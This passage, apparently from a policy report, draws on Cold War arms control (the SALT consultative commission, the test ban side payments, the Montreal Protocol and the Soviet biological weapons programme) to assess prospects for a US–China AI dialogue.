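| Keep ships clear of the other fleet | Keep agents out of critical networks | Identifying whose agent it is |
| Do not simulate attacks | Do not test cyberattacks on the other country's systems | Telling a test from spying or an attack |
| Report incidents through naval attachés | Report them through named technical staff | Companies may know first |
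| Review incidents every year | Compare logs and agree on changes | Logs may be secret or falsified |
| Announce large manoeuvres | Announce large training runs or military AI exercises | Checking the announcement |

The equivalent of a large manoeuvre might be a training run above an agreed amount of computing power. Governments could announce such runs 42 days ahead, as they did with military exercises after Stockholm. But satellites can photograph a tank division, while a data centre training a new model may look the same from above as one serving customers. Inspectors would therefore need access to records that companies guard closely.

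An accurate announcement of a training run could also make the rival more afraid. Notice of a military manoeuvre reassured rivals because the soldiers were expected to go home afterwards, whereas a successful training run leaves its owner with a more capable model. A rival told about the run six weeks in advance might use the time to start a larger run.

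## Standing commissions that let limited agreements grow

The yearly meetings of American and Soviet naval officers kept the agreement between their fleets working, but nobody had given the officers the job of expanding it. Parties to an agreement can give that job to a *standing consultative body*, a permanent commission in which they settle doubts about compliance and adjust the terms.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

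In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Article XIII of the treaty required them to set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss doubts about compliance, agree on how to dismantle surplus weapons, and consider amendments and further limits. The commission had no end date because the treaty had none.

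The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), a declassified hearing with the first two American commissioners, describes how the SALT I commission worked. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. Sidney Graybeal, who had studied foreign missiles at the CIA for 14 years, led the American side until 1976, and his counterpart was a Soviet general. The two sides met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either could call an extra session or write to the other between meetings.

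The rules kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Graybeal told the senators that this gave neither man a veto over his own government. The administration informed six congressional committees of any understandings the commissioners reached, but other people learned little. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 1986 what Moscow had told the commission about a disputed radar, a minister replied that its proceedings were confidential, according to Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament.

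An American complaint began with an intelligence report. Officials from several agencies compared the report with the text of the agreement and considered how much a question would reveal about American spying. If the president approved, the commissioner put the question to his Soviet counterpart, and analysts in Washington checked the answer against new intelligence. In March 1975, President Ford discussed compliance with his secretaries of state and defence and the head of the CIA, according to National Security Council minutes (1975).

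According to Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal, complaints took up only a small part of the commission's time. Soviet officials made sure to raise about as many complaints as the Americans did.

### Silos and silo covers

In 1973, American intelligence found the Soviet Union building silos of a new design at several missile sites. The interim agreement barred both countries from starting to build additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, so silos meant for such missiles would have violated it. The Soviets answered that the silos were hardened launch-control posts. The commissioners discussed them in 1975 and 1976 while the Americans gathered more evidence. In early 1977, the United States concluded that the Soviet explanation was true and closed the matter, though it kept watching the silos.

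One Soviet complaint was about the prefabricated shelters, each about 2,700 square feet, that the United States placed over missile silos while modernising them. The agreement banned deliberate concealment that impeded checking by satellite. The United States replied that the shelters kept out the weather. In 1977 it cut their size by almost half, but the Soviets said they still blocked the view. The United States stopped using them in May 1979, and the two governments wrote a ban on such covers into SALT II, the next treaty on offensive weapons.

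In the first case, the commission gave both sides time to establish a fact. In the second, they could find a remedy without agreeing on motives, because the United States had other ways to protect its silos from snow. The commission did not settle that dispute alone, since the final rule on covers came from the SALT II negotiations.

### What the commission produced

In July 1974, the two foreign ministers signed detailed procedures that the commission had drafted for dismantling surplus weapons. When a Soviet submarine carrying replacement missiles left for sea trials, Moscow had four months to dismantle the older launchers it replaced. Repairing a dismantled launcher had to take longer than building a new one.

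By early 1976, the Soviet Union had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 launchers. Its officials admitted this before the Americans could raise it, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to send no more such submarines on sea trials until they had. The State Department later reported that Moscow kept both promises. But the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction*, written that autumn, counted only 39 of the 67 launchers then due as certainly dismantled in full. At another 20, crews had essentially finished but left some equipment behind. Graybeal called the missed deadline the only clear Soviet violation he knew of, and he did not believe it had given Moscow extra usable launchers.

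The commission also clarified the ABM Treaty's rule on test ranges. After the Soviet Union installed a new radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, the two sides agreed which Soviet ranges already counted under the treaty and how a country could establish a new one. In 1976 the commissioners signed a protocol to speed up the urgent warnings promised in the 1971 accidents agreement.

These achievements made existing promises more precise, but they did not lower any limit on weapons. In 1974 the two countries reduced the number of missile defence areas each could have from two to one, but their leaders made that change at a summit. The commission then drafted the procedures for moving a permitted site. SALT II would have given it further duties, including keeping an agreed count of each side's weapons, but the United States never ratified the treaty. This record is closest to what Schmitter called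 build-up, in which states give a body more authority over the same task.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983, an American satellite detected a huge radar that the Soviet Union had been building for several years near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help direct a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory.

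General Richard Ellis, by then the American commissioner, asked his counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, to halt construction of the radar while they discussed it. Starodubov refused. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) reported, from a leaked government document, that Starodubov said the radar would track spacecraft. Ellis answered that it faced the wrong way to follow Soviet launches or landings, closely resembled known early-warning radars, and filled a gap in their coverage.

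For years Soviet officials maintained that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, although some of them knew this was false. In a note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet arms control adviser Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that the radar contradicted the treaty. The Soviets also complained about a new American radar in Greenland, which the United States defended as the modernisation of an old one.

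Construction stopped in October 1987. The following year, Moscow offered to dismantle the station if Washington promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The offer reflected Soviet fear of Reagan's plans for missile defence. Washington wanted the radar gone without conditions. *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) declared that the United States could not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. The USSR delegation (1988) replied the next day that the station was for tracking objects in space.

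In September 1989, Gorbachev promised President Bush that he would remove the radar station unconditionally. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament in October, calling the station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid". He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth and implied that the military had misled it. Given Katayev's note, ignorance is a poor explanation for the last three years of delay. Dismantling began in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

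Why did the commission manage with silos and fail with the radar? Let V be what a state expects to lose by leaving a breach in place, C the cost of correcting it, and F the embarrassment of backing down. The state will correct the breach if

V > C + F.

Private meetings reduce F, and technical experts can sometimes find a remedy that reduces C. Both costs were small for the silo covers. But correcting the radar violation meant demolishing an expensive building, because the violation was its location. Washington had also accused Moscow in public, and an ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the dispute had become a matter of "face".

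V depends mainly on how much a government wants the agreement and anything else its rival will withhold. By 1989 the Soviet leaders badly wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, and the radar was an obstacle to it. The commission had kept the complaint under discussion, but it could not have made them want the treaty.

### Did secrecy bury violations?

Melvin Laird, a former US defence secretary, claimed in *Reader's Digest* that Moscow had flagrantly and repeatedly broken its treaties. At the 1979 hearing, Senator John Glenn suspected that an administration that had spent millions promoting a treaty would be slow to expose violations of it. Senator Edmund Muskie worried that the public heard specific accusations and then only a general assurance that officials had resolved everything.

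Graybeal replied that anyone who wanted a treaty to last would raise doubts early, because an unanswered question would eventually undermine the agreement. Buchheim said Soviet officials would tolerate almost any accusation in private, even of cheating, but reacted badly to accusations made in public. Both men had led the commission they were defending, and censors removed parts of their testimony. But the Senate Intelligence Committee, which expected Moscow to exploit every ambiguity in SALT II, also called the commission a valuable forum for resolving compliance questions.

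The dispute over the Soviet SS-19 missile shows why the two camps could disagree about the same facts. During the 1972 negotiations, the United States failed to get Soviet agreement on how large a "light" missile could be, so it announced its own definition. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which exceeded that size. The Americans raised this in the commission in 1975, almost two years after the first test, and dropped it there when the SALT II negotiators took it up. Critics could call that burying a violation, but Moscow had never accepted the American definition, so the commission had no agreed limit to enforce.

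The Krasnoyarsk radar counts against the narrower charge that secrecy hid cheating, since the Reagan administration publicised the violation. But it supports the worry that a commission's discussions can miss violations. Soviet workers were building the radar while commissioners met in Geneva, and it was revealed by a satellite rather than by those meetings.

Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that public accusations of cheating made useful discussion harder during Reagan's first term, when Washington also gave the commission a much smaller role. When a government uses such a body less, the body can resolve fewer complaints, and critics can then cite the unresolved ones as proof that it never worked.

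### The commissions that followed

The INF Treaty of 1987 created a Special Verification Commission that met at either side's request, and it met often while the United States and the Soviet Union were destroying their missiles. It then did not meet for more than a decade, until the United States called a session in November 2016, two years after publicly accusing Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the violation, further talks did not resolve it, and the treaty ended in August 2019. An earlier meeting might have clarified some facts, but a Russian government that wanted the missile would still have had little reason to give it up.

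New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, created a better commission on paper. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise. The commission could also change technical parts of the treaty's protocol without ratification, as long as the changes did not affect substantive rights or duties.

The commission stopped working because of the war in Ukraine. Inspections had paused during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. The two sides were due to discuss this in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the session just before it was to begin. The legal duty to meet made Russia's absence easy to see but could not force it to attend. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, while promising to respect its main limits. The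 treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightened

The most successful agreement of this kind, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, limited chemicals rather than weapons. Governments promised to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. These gases, used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The promised cuts were too small to save the ozone layer, but the protocol required governments to review them regularly.

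Starting in 1990, governments had to reassess the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the available substitutes and their cost. They could then make an *adjustment*, a tighter limit on a chemical the protocol already covered. If they could not agree unanimously, a two-thirds vote was enough, provided that the majority also accounted for enough of the world's consumption of the chemicals. An adjustment normally took effect after six months and bound every party, including any that had voted against it, without new ratification. Adding a new chemical was harder because it required an amendment that each country had to ratify.

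In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 instead of just halving them. Two years later they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. They also added other chemicals by amendment and created a fund to help poorer countries comply.

The procedure worked well partly because governments came to want the result. Evidence linking CFCs to the ozone hole over Antarctica grew stronger soon after the signing, and in 1988 the American manufacturer DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Companies that could sell substitutes had less to fear from a ban, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. With those incentives in place, governments could tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty each time. AI differs from CFCs because some leaders expect it to let their country dominate its rivals, and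 no country expected that from a larger stock of CFCs.

### What the AI dialogue has

Five design features helped these agreements develop. A fixed next meeting spares governments from deciding each time whether to talk. The power to change the terms lets them use what they learn. Working groups turn a general promise into procedures that engineers can follow. A reporting duty gives governments regular information, and a dispute procedure gives them a way to handle complaints before they become public quarrels.

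| Feature | Standing Consultative Commission | Montreal Protocol | US–China AI dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed next meeting | At least two sessions a year | Regular meetings; expert review at least every four years | One exchange due in November 2026, unconfirmed; no regular schedule announced |
| Power to change terms | Could draft procedures and consider amendments | Parties can tighten existing limits without new ratification | None announced |
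| Technical working groups | Created as needed | Permanent expert panels | None announced |
| Dispute procedure | Either commissioner could raise a question | A committee examines cases of non-compliance | None announced |
| Reporting duty | Regular notices of dismantling | Yearly data on production and trade | An incident channel, with no definition of an incident |

Washington and Beijing also have no agreed limit on AI capability for a commission to interpret or tighten. The Standing Consultative Commission interpreted limits that the United States and the Soviet Union had already signed, and the Montreal procedure tightened limits already in the protocol. Even a small first obligation, such as reporting a defined class of incidents, would give a commission something to check and improve.

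Staffing is another difficulty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 talks, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the officials who know most about testing models often have little power over them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience evaluating advanced models, but it cannot block a release. A June 2026 executive order encourages but does not require companies to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. In April 2026, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he used to work for Anthropic.

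China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes, and some of them test models, but the association itself does not. The foreign ministry speaks for China in international talks on AI but cannot direct the ministries, security services and military that control the technology. He Lifeng, who leads the Chinese side of the dialogue, is senior but works mainly on finance and trade. Bessent has the president's trust but only a small staff to coordinate the American agencies.

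The Soviet and American commissioners did not make the final decisions either, but they had the support of officials who could assess a complaint, and they could reach their leaders quickly. An AI commission could copy that arrangement by having CAISI and a Chinese institute compare methods while a senior official on each side reported to the president. Asia Society similarly suggests technical channels under political supervision, starting with risks such as cyberattacks and biological misuse. It thinks chemical, biological and nuclear dangers may be the easiest place to start. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024, and China's official AI safety framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse.

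Asia Society attributes the collapse of the 2024 Geneva channel mainly to its reliance on generalists rather than institutions with technical capacity and authority over advanced models. That explanation fits the leadership of the Chinese team better than it fits McGuire's account of the American team's, and it leaves out the dispute over chips. The Geneva channel also had no agreed schedule. The Standing Consultative Commission kept meeting under Nixon, Ford and Carter, and it outlasted Reagan's presidency, although files at the Reagan Library include advice to him on postponing a session. Agreeing to two dates a year would be a small commitment for Washington and Beijing, and the next American administration would then have to cancel a meeting to end the dialogue, not just fail to arrange one.

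## Arms agreements that were paid for with new weapons programmes

A government has to get an arms agreement past its critics at home. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a president usually has to win over some senators who dislike it. Bargaining often changes their votes when debate does not, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Political scientists call a concession made to win such support a *side payment*. In arms control, critics usually ask the government to build more in areas the agreement does not restrict, because it can do so without breaking its promise to the rival.

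If winning over a treaty's critics takes too many new weapons, its supporters may decide the treaty is no longer worth having.

A side payment speeds up a race only if it produces weapons that the state would not have built anyway. Let L be the building that an agreement prevents, P the building that its critics are promised, and P₀ the part of P that would have happened without the agreement. Then

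net restraint = L − (P − P₀).

Suppose a treaty stops a state from building 100 missiles, and its critics get money for 80 missiles of a type it doesn't cover. If the state would have built 60 of those 80 without the treaty, the treaty still prevents a net 80 missiles. If it would have built none of them, the treaty prevents only 20. Historians can find what was limited and what was funded in treaties and budgets, but they have to estimate what would have been built without the treaty. Most disagreements about the agreements of 1963 and 1972 are about that estimate.

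### From a full test ban to a partial one

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out whether anyone could enforce a ban on all tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The day after they finished their report, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same. All three stopped that autumn and began negotiating a permanent ban.

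The experts had left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors. Inspection mattered because a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. In January 1959, American officials announced new data suggesting that far more earthquakes would be hard to tell from tests than the experts had thought. The data were wrong because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, but their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Soviet negotiators had rightly challenged the numbers, which they saw as a diversion.

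The dispute then turned to how many inspections a year each country would allow. In the early 1960s, the United States usually asked for 20, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. By then the United States was asking for eight to ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

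Even a gap of two or three inspections was hard to close because inspections mattered to both sides for reasons beyond telling earthquakes from nuclear tests. Eisenhower had wanted inspectors partly to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. In July 1963 he ruled out even one inspection and accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. Negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days.

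Underground tests stayed legal mainly because the two governments could not agree on how to check a ban on them. But some American officials had wanted that exemption all along. In January 1959 John McCone, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that made American nuclear weapons, proposed banning atmospheric tests and letting underground ones continue until the two sides had worked out how to check a ban. In their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (June 1963), the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, judged that a ban on all tests would be incompatible with national security unless it allowed small explosions and adequate inspection.

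### The four safeguards

The Joint Chiefs of Staff could probably have defeated even the partial treaty by testifying against it. In August 1963 they agreed to support it if the government adopted four safeguards. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists them: "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better means of detecting Soviet cheating.

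The Chiefs worried most about "euphoria" in the West, which they feared would make Americans and their allies less willing to pay for defence. Their remedy for this false reassurance, a belief that danger has fallen by more than it has, was to keep building weapons. They also hoped the treaty would deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They thought these gains outweighed its technical disadvantages, so the tests Kennedy offered were not their only reason to support it.

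On 10 September, Kennedy promised the four safeguards in a letter to the Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders. The letter helped win over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen. Two weeks later, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Moscow made a similar argument to its own critics, so neither superpower had to defend the treaty as a restraint on its own weapons. When China attacked the treaty, the Soviet government answered that it could still test underground and enlarge its nuclear stockpile, according to a statement a senator read out in the U.S. Senate's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* debate.

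The test counts below come from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. They run to the end of 1963, so the first column includes a few months after the signing.

| | Tests to the end of 1963 | Of which underground | Tests after 1963 | Average a year, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 349 | 132 | 683 | 18 and 24 |
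| Soviet Union | 221 | 2 | 494 | 15 and 18 |

The United States and the Soviet Union both tested more often after the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty than before it, and all their later tests were underground. But comparing the averages makes the treaty look less effective than it was, because the earlier period includes the first years of the nuclear age and a moratorium of almost three years. In 1962, after the moratorium collapsed, the United States held 96 tests and the Soviet Union 79, and neither came close to those numbers again.

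The United States had also carried out 57 underground tests in 1962, before the Chiefs asked for safeguards, and its highest annual total afterwards was 56, in 1968. The first safeguard therefore protected an existing programme more than it created one, so P₀ was probably large. But the promise made it harder for a later president to wind the programme down. The Soviet Union had almost no experience of underground testing, so its programme changed more.

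In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said that without the testing since 1963, the United States would not have had the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles, only systems that might have been a fraction as effective. Walske was defending his own programme and had reason to exaggerate. But the tests mattered for the next treaty, because both missiles carried several warheads each, and the 1972 agreement did not restrict this.

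### What the test ban achieved

The treaty's clearest benefit was to public health, because the three countries that negotiated it stopped testing in the atmosphere. A US government study in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 American deaths. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. Kennedy had hoped the treaty would hold China back, but China exploded its first device in October 1964.

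The treaty also committed its members to seek an end to all tests. The preamble to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons, refers to that commitment. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1996 they signed a comprehensive ban. This sequence supports the stepping-stone claim, but it took 33 years, and the last step came after the Cold War had ended. The 1996 treaty is still not in force because nine countries that must ratify it have not done so, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

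The partial test ban may have delayed the full one. Kimball and Boese argue in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that it reduced public pressure for further limits by ending the most visible and frightening tests. People who had feared radioactive milk had less reason to march against explosions under the Nevada desert. Governments might have failed to agree on a full ban even with the marches, because they still disagreed over inspections. Even so, one way limited cooperation could provide cover for racing is by producing a safety benefit that leads the public to stop asking for restraint.

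The government later relaxed one of the Chiefs' conditions, the duty to be ready for atmospheric tests. President Ford reduced it to keeping a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress banned spending on it in 1993. Presidents and senators kept offering updated safeguards for later treaties. In 1990 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to approve two treaties limiting underground tests, with such a package attached. In 1999 it rejected the comprehensive test ban 51 to 48, although the Chiefs supported it with safeguards.

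### SALT I and the price of its support

In May 1972, President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a five-year agreement on offensive missiles along with the treaty on missile defences. The agreement froze land-based launchers for long-range missiles at 1,054 for the United States and just over 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The Americans could keep their 41 missile submarines with 656 missiles, or have up to 44 if they retired older missiles. The Soviets could have up to 62 modern submarines with 950 missiles on the same condition. The agreement didn't limit bombers, in which the Americans were well ahead.

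The SALT I Interim Agreement didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun to install multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send warheads to several targets. Minuteman III carried three warheads and Poseidon about ten. Article IV, in the text reprinted by the National Academies, expressly permitted both countries to modernise and replace their missiles. An agreed interpretation let them enlarge their silos by 10 to 15 per cent, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

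The National Security Archive's *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, which the White House used to defend the agreement, explains why the negotiators failed to limit MIRVs. The United States wanted to ban testing and deployment, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but rejected the inspections needed to verify a production ban. Because the Americans had already tested their MIRVs, a test ban would have stopped mainly the Soviets. The Soviet proposal would have let the Soviets catch up on testing while the American missiles stayed in storage.

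According to the same notes, the agreement would interrupt Soviet programmes "while we continue our own programs", and MIRVs were expected to raise the number of warheads on Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100. The notes also included a request that Congress approve the agreements early and strongly support new weapons, including the B-1 bomber and a missile submarine called ULMS, later renamed Trident.

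On 6 June, eleven days after the signing, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused money for the submarine and other offensive weapons. Senate hearings on a related amendment to the military budget request opened the same day, according to the catalogue entry for the U.S. Congress' *Amended military authorization request related to strategic arms limitation agreement* (1972). Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *SALT's Rise and Fall* (2012) that Admiral Thomas Moorer, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, also made his support depend on modernisation, and that the package included cruise missiles.

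Nixon wanted the new weapons but did not want to link them openly to the arms agreements. *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President’s Assistant*, a tape transcript published by the State Department, shows him worrying that Laird's threat would start a fight with senators who favoured arms control. Secretary of State William Rogers added that hawks might want to delay ratification until they had seen the defence budget. Nixon and his advisers decided to tell Congress that the agreements and the weapons should each be judged on their own merits. Yet the terms of the agreements already protected the ULMS submarine. Before the signing, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had told him and Laird that "we must have an agreement that preserves the ULMS", according to another State Department transcript.

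William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the American SALT I delegation, told senators that the agreements gave up too much and that he could not recommend them. But he expected the Senate to approve them, and he urged those who voted yes to say "Yes, but…" and provide more money for defence (Van Cleave 1972, *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*). Only two senators voted against each agreement.

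The promised weapons had mixed fates.

| Promised weapon | What happened |
|---|---|
| Trident submarine | Entered service in 1981 |
| B-1 bomber | President Carter cancelled production in 1977; President Reagan revived it in 1981 |
| Long-range cruise missiles | Entered service in the 1980s |
| Missile defence site at Washington | Never built |

The Chiefs had recommended the Washington site, and Laird had assured the White House in writing that Congress would fund it. On the tape, Kissinger called the choice a major mistake, and Rogers thought the site was a waste of money, though it might have some psychological value. Nixon decided to ask Congress for it anyway, partly because failing to build what he had negotiated would send the Soviets the wrong signal. An administration can therefore ask for a weapon it barely wants because an agreement allows it.

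### Whether SALT steered the race or capped it

The United States had roughly 5,700 strategic warheads in 1972 and 9,200 in 1979. The Soviet total rose from about 2,500 to 5,000 over the same years, as Moscow deployed its own MIRVs from the middle of the decade. Krepon concludes that modernisation on both sides "vitiated these constraints". On this view, the superpowers limited launchers, which satellites could count most easily, and competed over the warheads they carried.

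Defenders of the agreement reply that the Soviet Union would have built more without it. According to the White House notes, Soviet shipyards were producing eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have reached 80 to 85 boats in five years, compared with the 62 that the agreement allowed. The United States could not have matched the Soviet Union's number of missiles before 1978. Nixon said in private that the United States was giving nothing up, because Congress would not have paid for a crash programme or another missile defence site.

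At 16 missiles a boat, the projected fleet would have carried about 1,300 missiles, while the agreement allowed 950. That reduction of roughly 350 holds only if Soviet shipyards would have kept up their pace. The case is weaker for land-based missiles because, even according to the notes, the Soviets might not have intended to build more of them. Van Cleave pointed out that the administration was now predicting 1,000 extra Soviet land-based missiles in five years, after earlier predicting that construction would soon level off. A government seeking support for an agreement has a reason to make the alternative look frightening, which inflates L.

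But SALT I did not create the MIRV race either, since the United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970 and would almost certainly have continued without the agreement. P₀ was again large, and Trident and the B-1 were also under development before the signing. The agreement probably made funding for those programmes more secure. Before leaving office, Nixon asked for $1.3 billion to speed up Trident, $500 million for the B-1 and $125 million for cruise missiles, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*.

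The limit on missile defences is the best argument for SALT I, because it removed one reason to build more missiles. The agreement also gave later negotiators launcher totals to work from. SALT II, signed in 1979, set ceilings on missiles with multiple warheads, and the START treaty of 1991 required deep cuts. By then Gorbachev had transformed Soviet policy, so START was only partly a result of SALT I.

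New weapons programmes did not win lasting support for arms control. According to Krepon, American officials and military leaders who felt the White House had manipulated them in 1972 became harsh critics of the next agreement. SALT II was in trouble in the Senate even before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

### What the pattern predicts for AI

If American and Chinese leaders ever accept a limit on AI, sceptics in both countries will probably ask for something in an area the limit doesn't cover. A ceiling on the computing power used to train a model would resemble the ceiling on launchers, because inspectors could count chips more easily than measure ability. Critics might then demand money for methods that get more ability from each chip, for data centres that run finished models, or for military uses outside the limit. They might also ask for licences to build, or for tighter controls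 on the rival. Researchers looking for such concessions should therefore compare budgets and regulations issued within weeks of an agreement with plans made before the negotiations.

Chip export controls would be an unusual concession to win support for an AI agreement. Underground tests and Trident submarines strengthened the American arsenal, while export controls mainly slow the other side. The controls could still encourage racing if Beijing responded by spending more on its own chips, or if American companies used their protected lead to build faster.

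The timing of the November 2026 rule on rented chips fits the pattern, since it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent, whose department helped direct the rule, may also have wanted to use it to show critics of China that talking to Beijing did not mean being lenient.

Coincidence is more likely than it seems. If Washington issues six important chip measures a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls in a particular week is 1 − (51/52)⁶, or about 11 per cent. With three important US–China meetings in the year, the chance that at least one falls in the same week as a chip measure is about 30 per cent. The figure of six is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a single match in the calendar is weak evidence of a link. The alleged smuggling of chips also gave Washington a reason to act.

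Officials also had less reason to offer critics concessions than in 1963 or 1972, because the Shenzhen understanding was oral, limited no model and needed no Senate vote. Nobody is known to have made their support for it conditional on the chip rule, as Laird publicly did with Trident. Private conditions could still come to light, since the most revealing evidence about 1972 was on a secret tape. For now, the rule looks more like a separate policy than a concession made to win support. Records showing that officials moved the rule forward to win over a particular critic of the talks would change that judgement.

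## The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after promising in the Biological Weapons Convention to give them up. By contrast, after the nuclear agreements of 1963 and 1972, both superpowers openly built the weapons those agreements still allowed. R Street, which favours talking to China about AI but not signing any agreements, bases much of its argument on the Soviet violation.

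### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which records the decision, separates biological weapons from chemical ones. The United States would keep chemical weapons to deter others from using them. By 1972 it had destroyed its biological stocks, and it converted the facilities.

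Britain had already given up its own programme and proposed a treaty. Nixon (1969) supported the aims of the British draft but wanted to make sure "that necessary safeguards are included". The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971. In the testimony *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, University of Maryland scholar Leitenberg (2014) says that American and Soviet negotiators settled the final text and removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection.

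The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons but allows work on defences. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme dated from 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Convention was signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion based on the new science of genetic engineering. The main new organisation was Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but answered to a directorate of the general staff. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), a secret edict ordered its creation in 1971, and further decrees followed in 1973, 1981 and 1985.

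Estimates of the programme's size depend on which institutes the researcher counts. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, spread across Biopreparat and three ministries. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 others under civilian cover. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the standard history, puts the workforce at 65,000.

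Most of those people knew only part of the truth. Biopreparat used two cover stories. It told the public that its institutes did civilian work, and told staff who could see otherwise that the work was defensive. Only people with a further clearance officially knew the real purpose. At one institute with 4,200 employees, 30 had that clearance, according to Leitenberg's slides for CISSM (2013), a research centre at his university. One senior scientist later thought that anybody who worked there must have guessed.

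### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies blamed an accident at a military laboratory in the city. The Carter and Reagan administrations raised the matter six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats answered, "You are harming the BWC" and "You are destroying détente."

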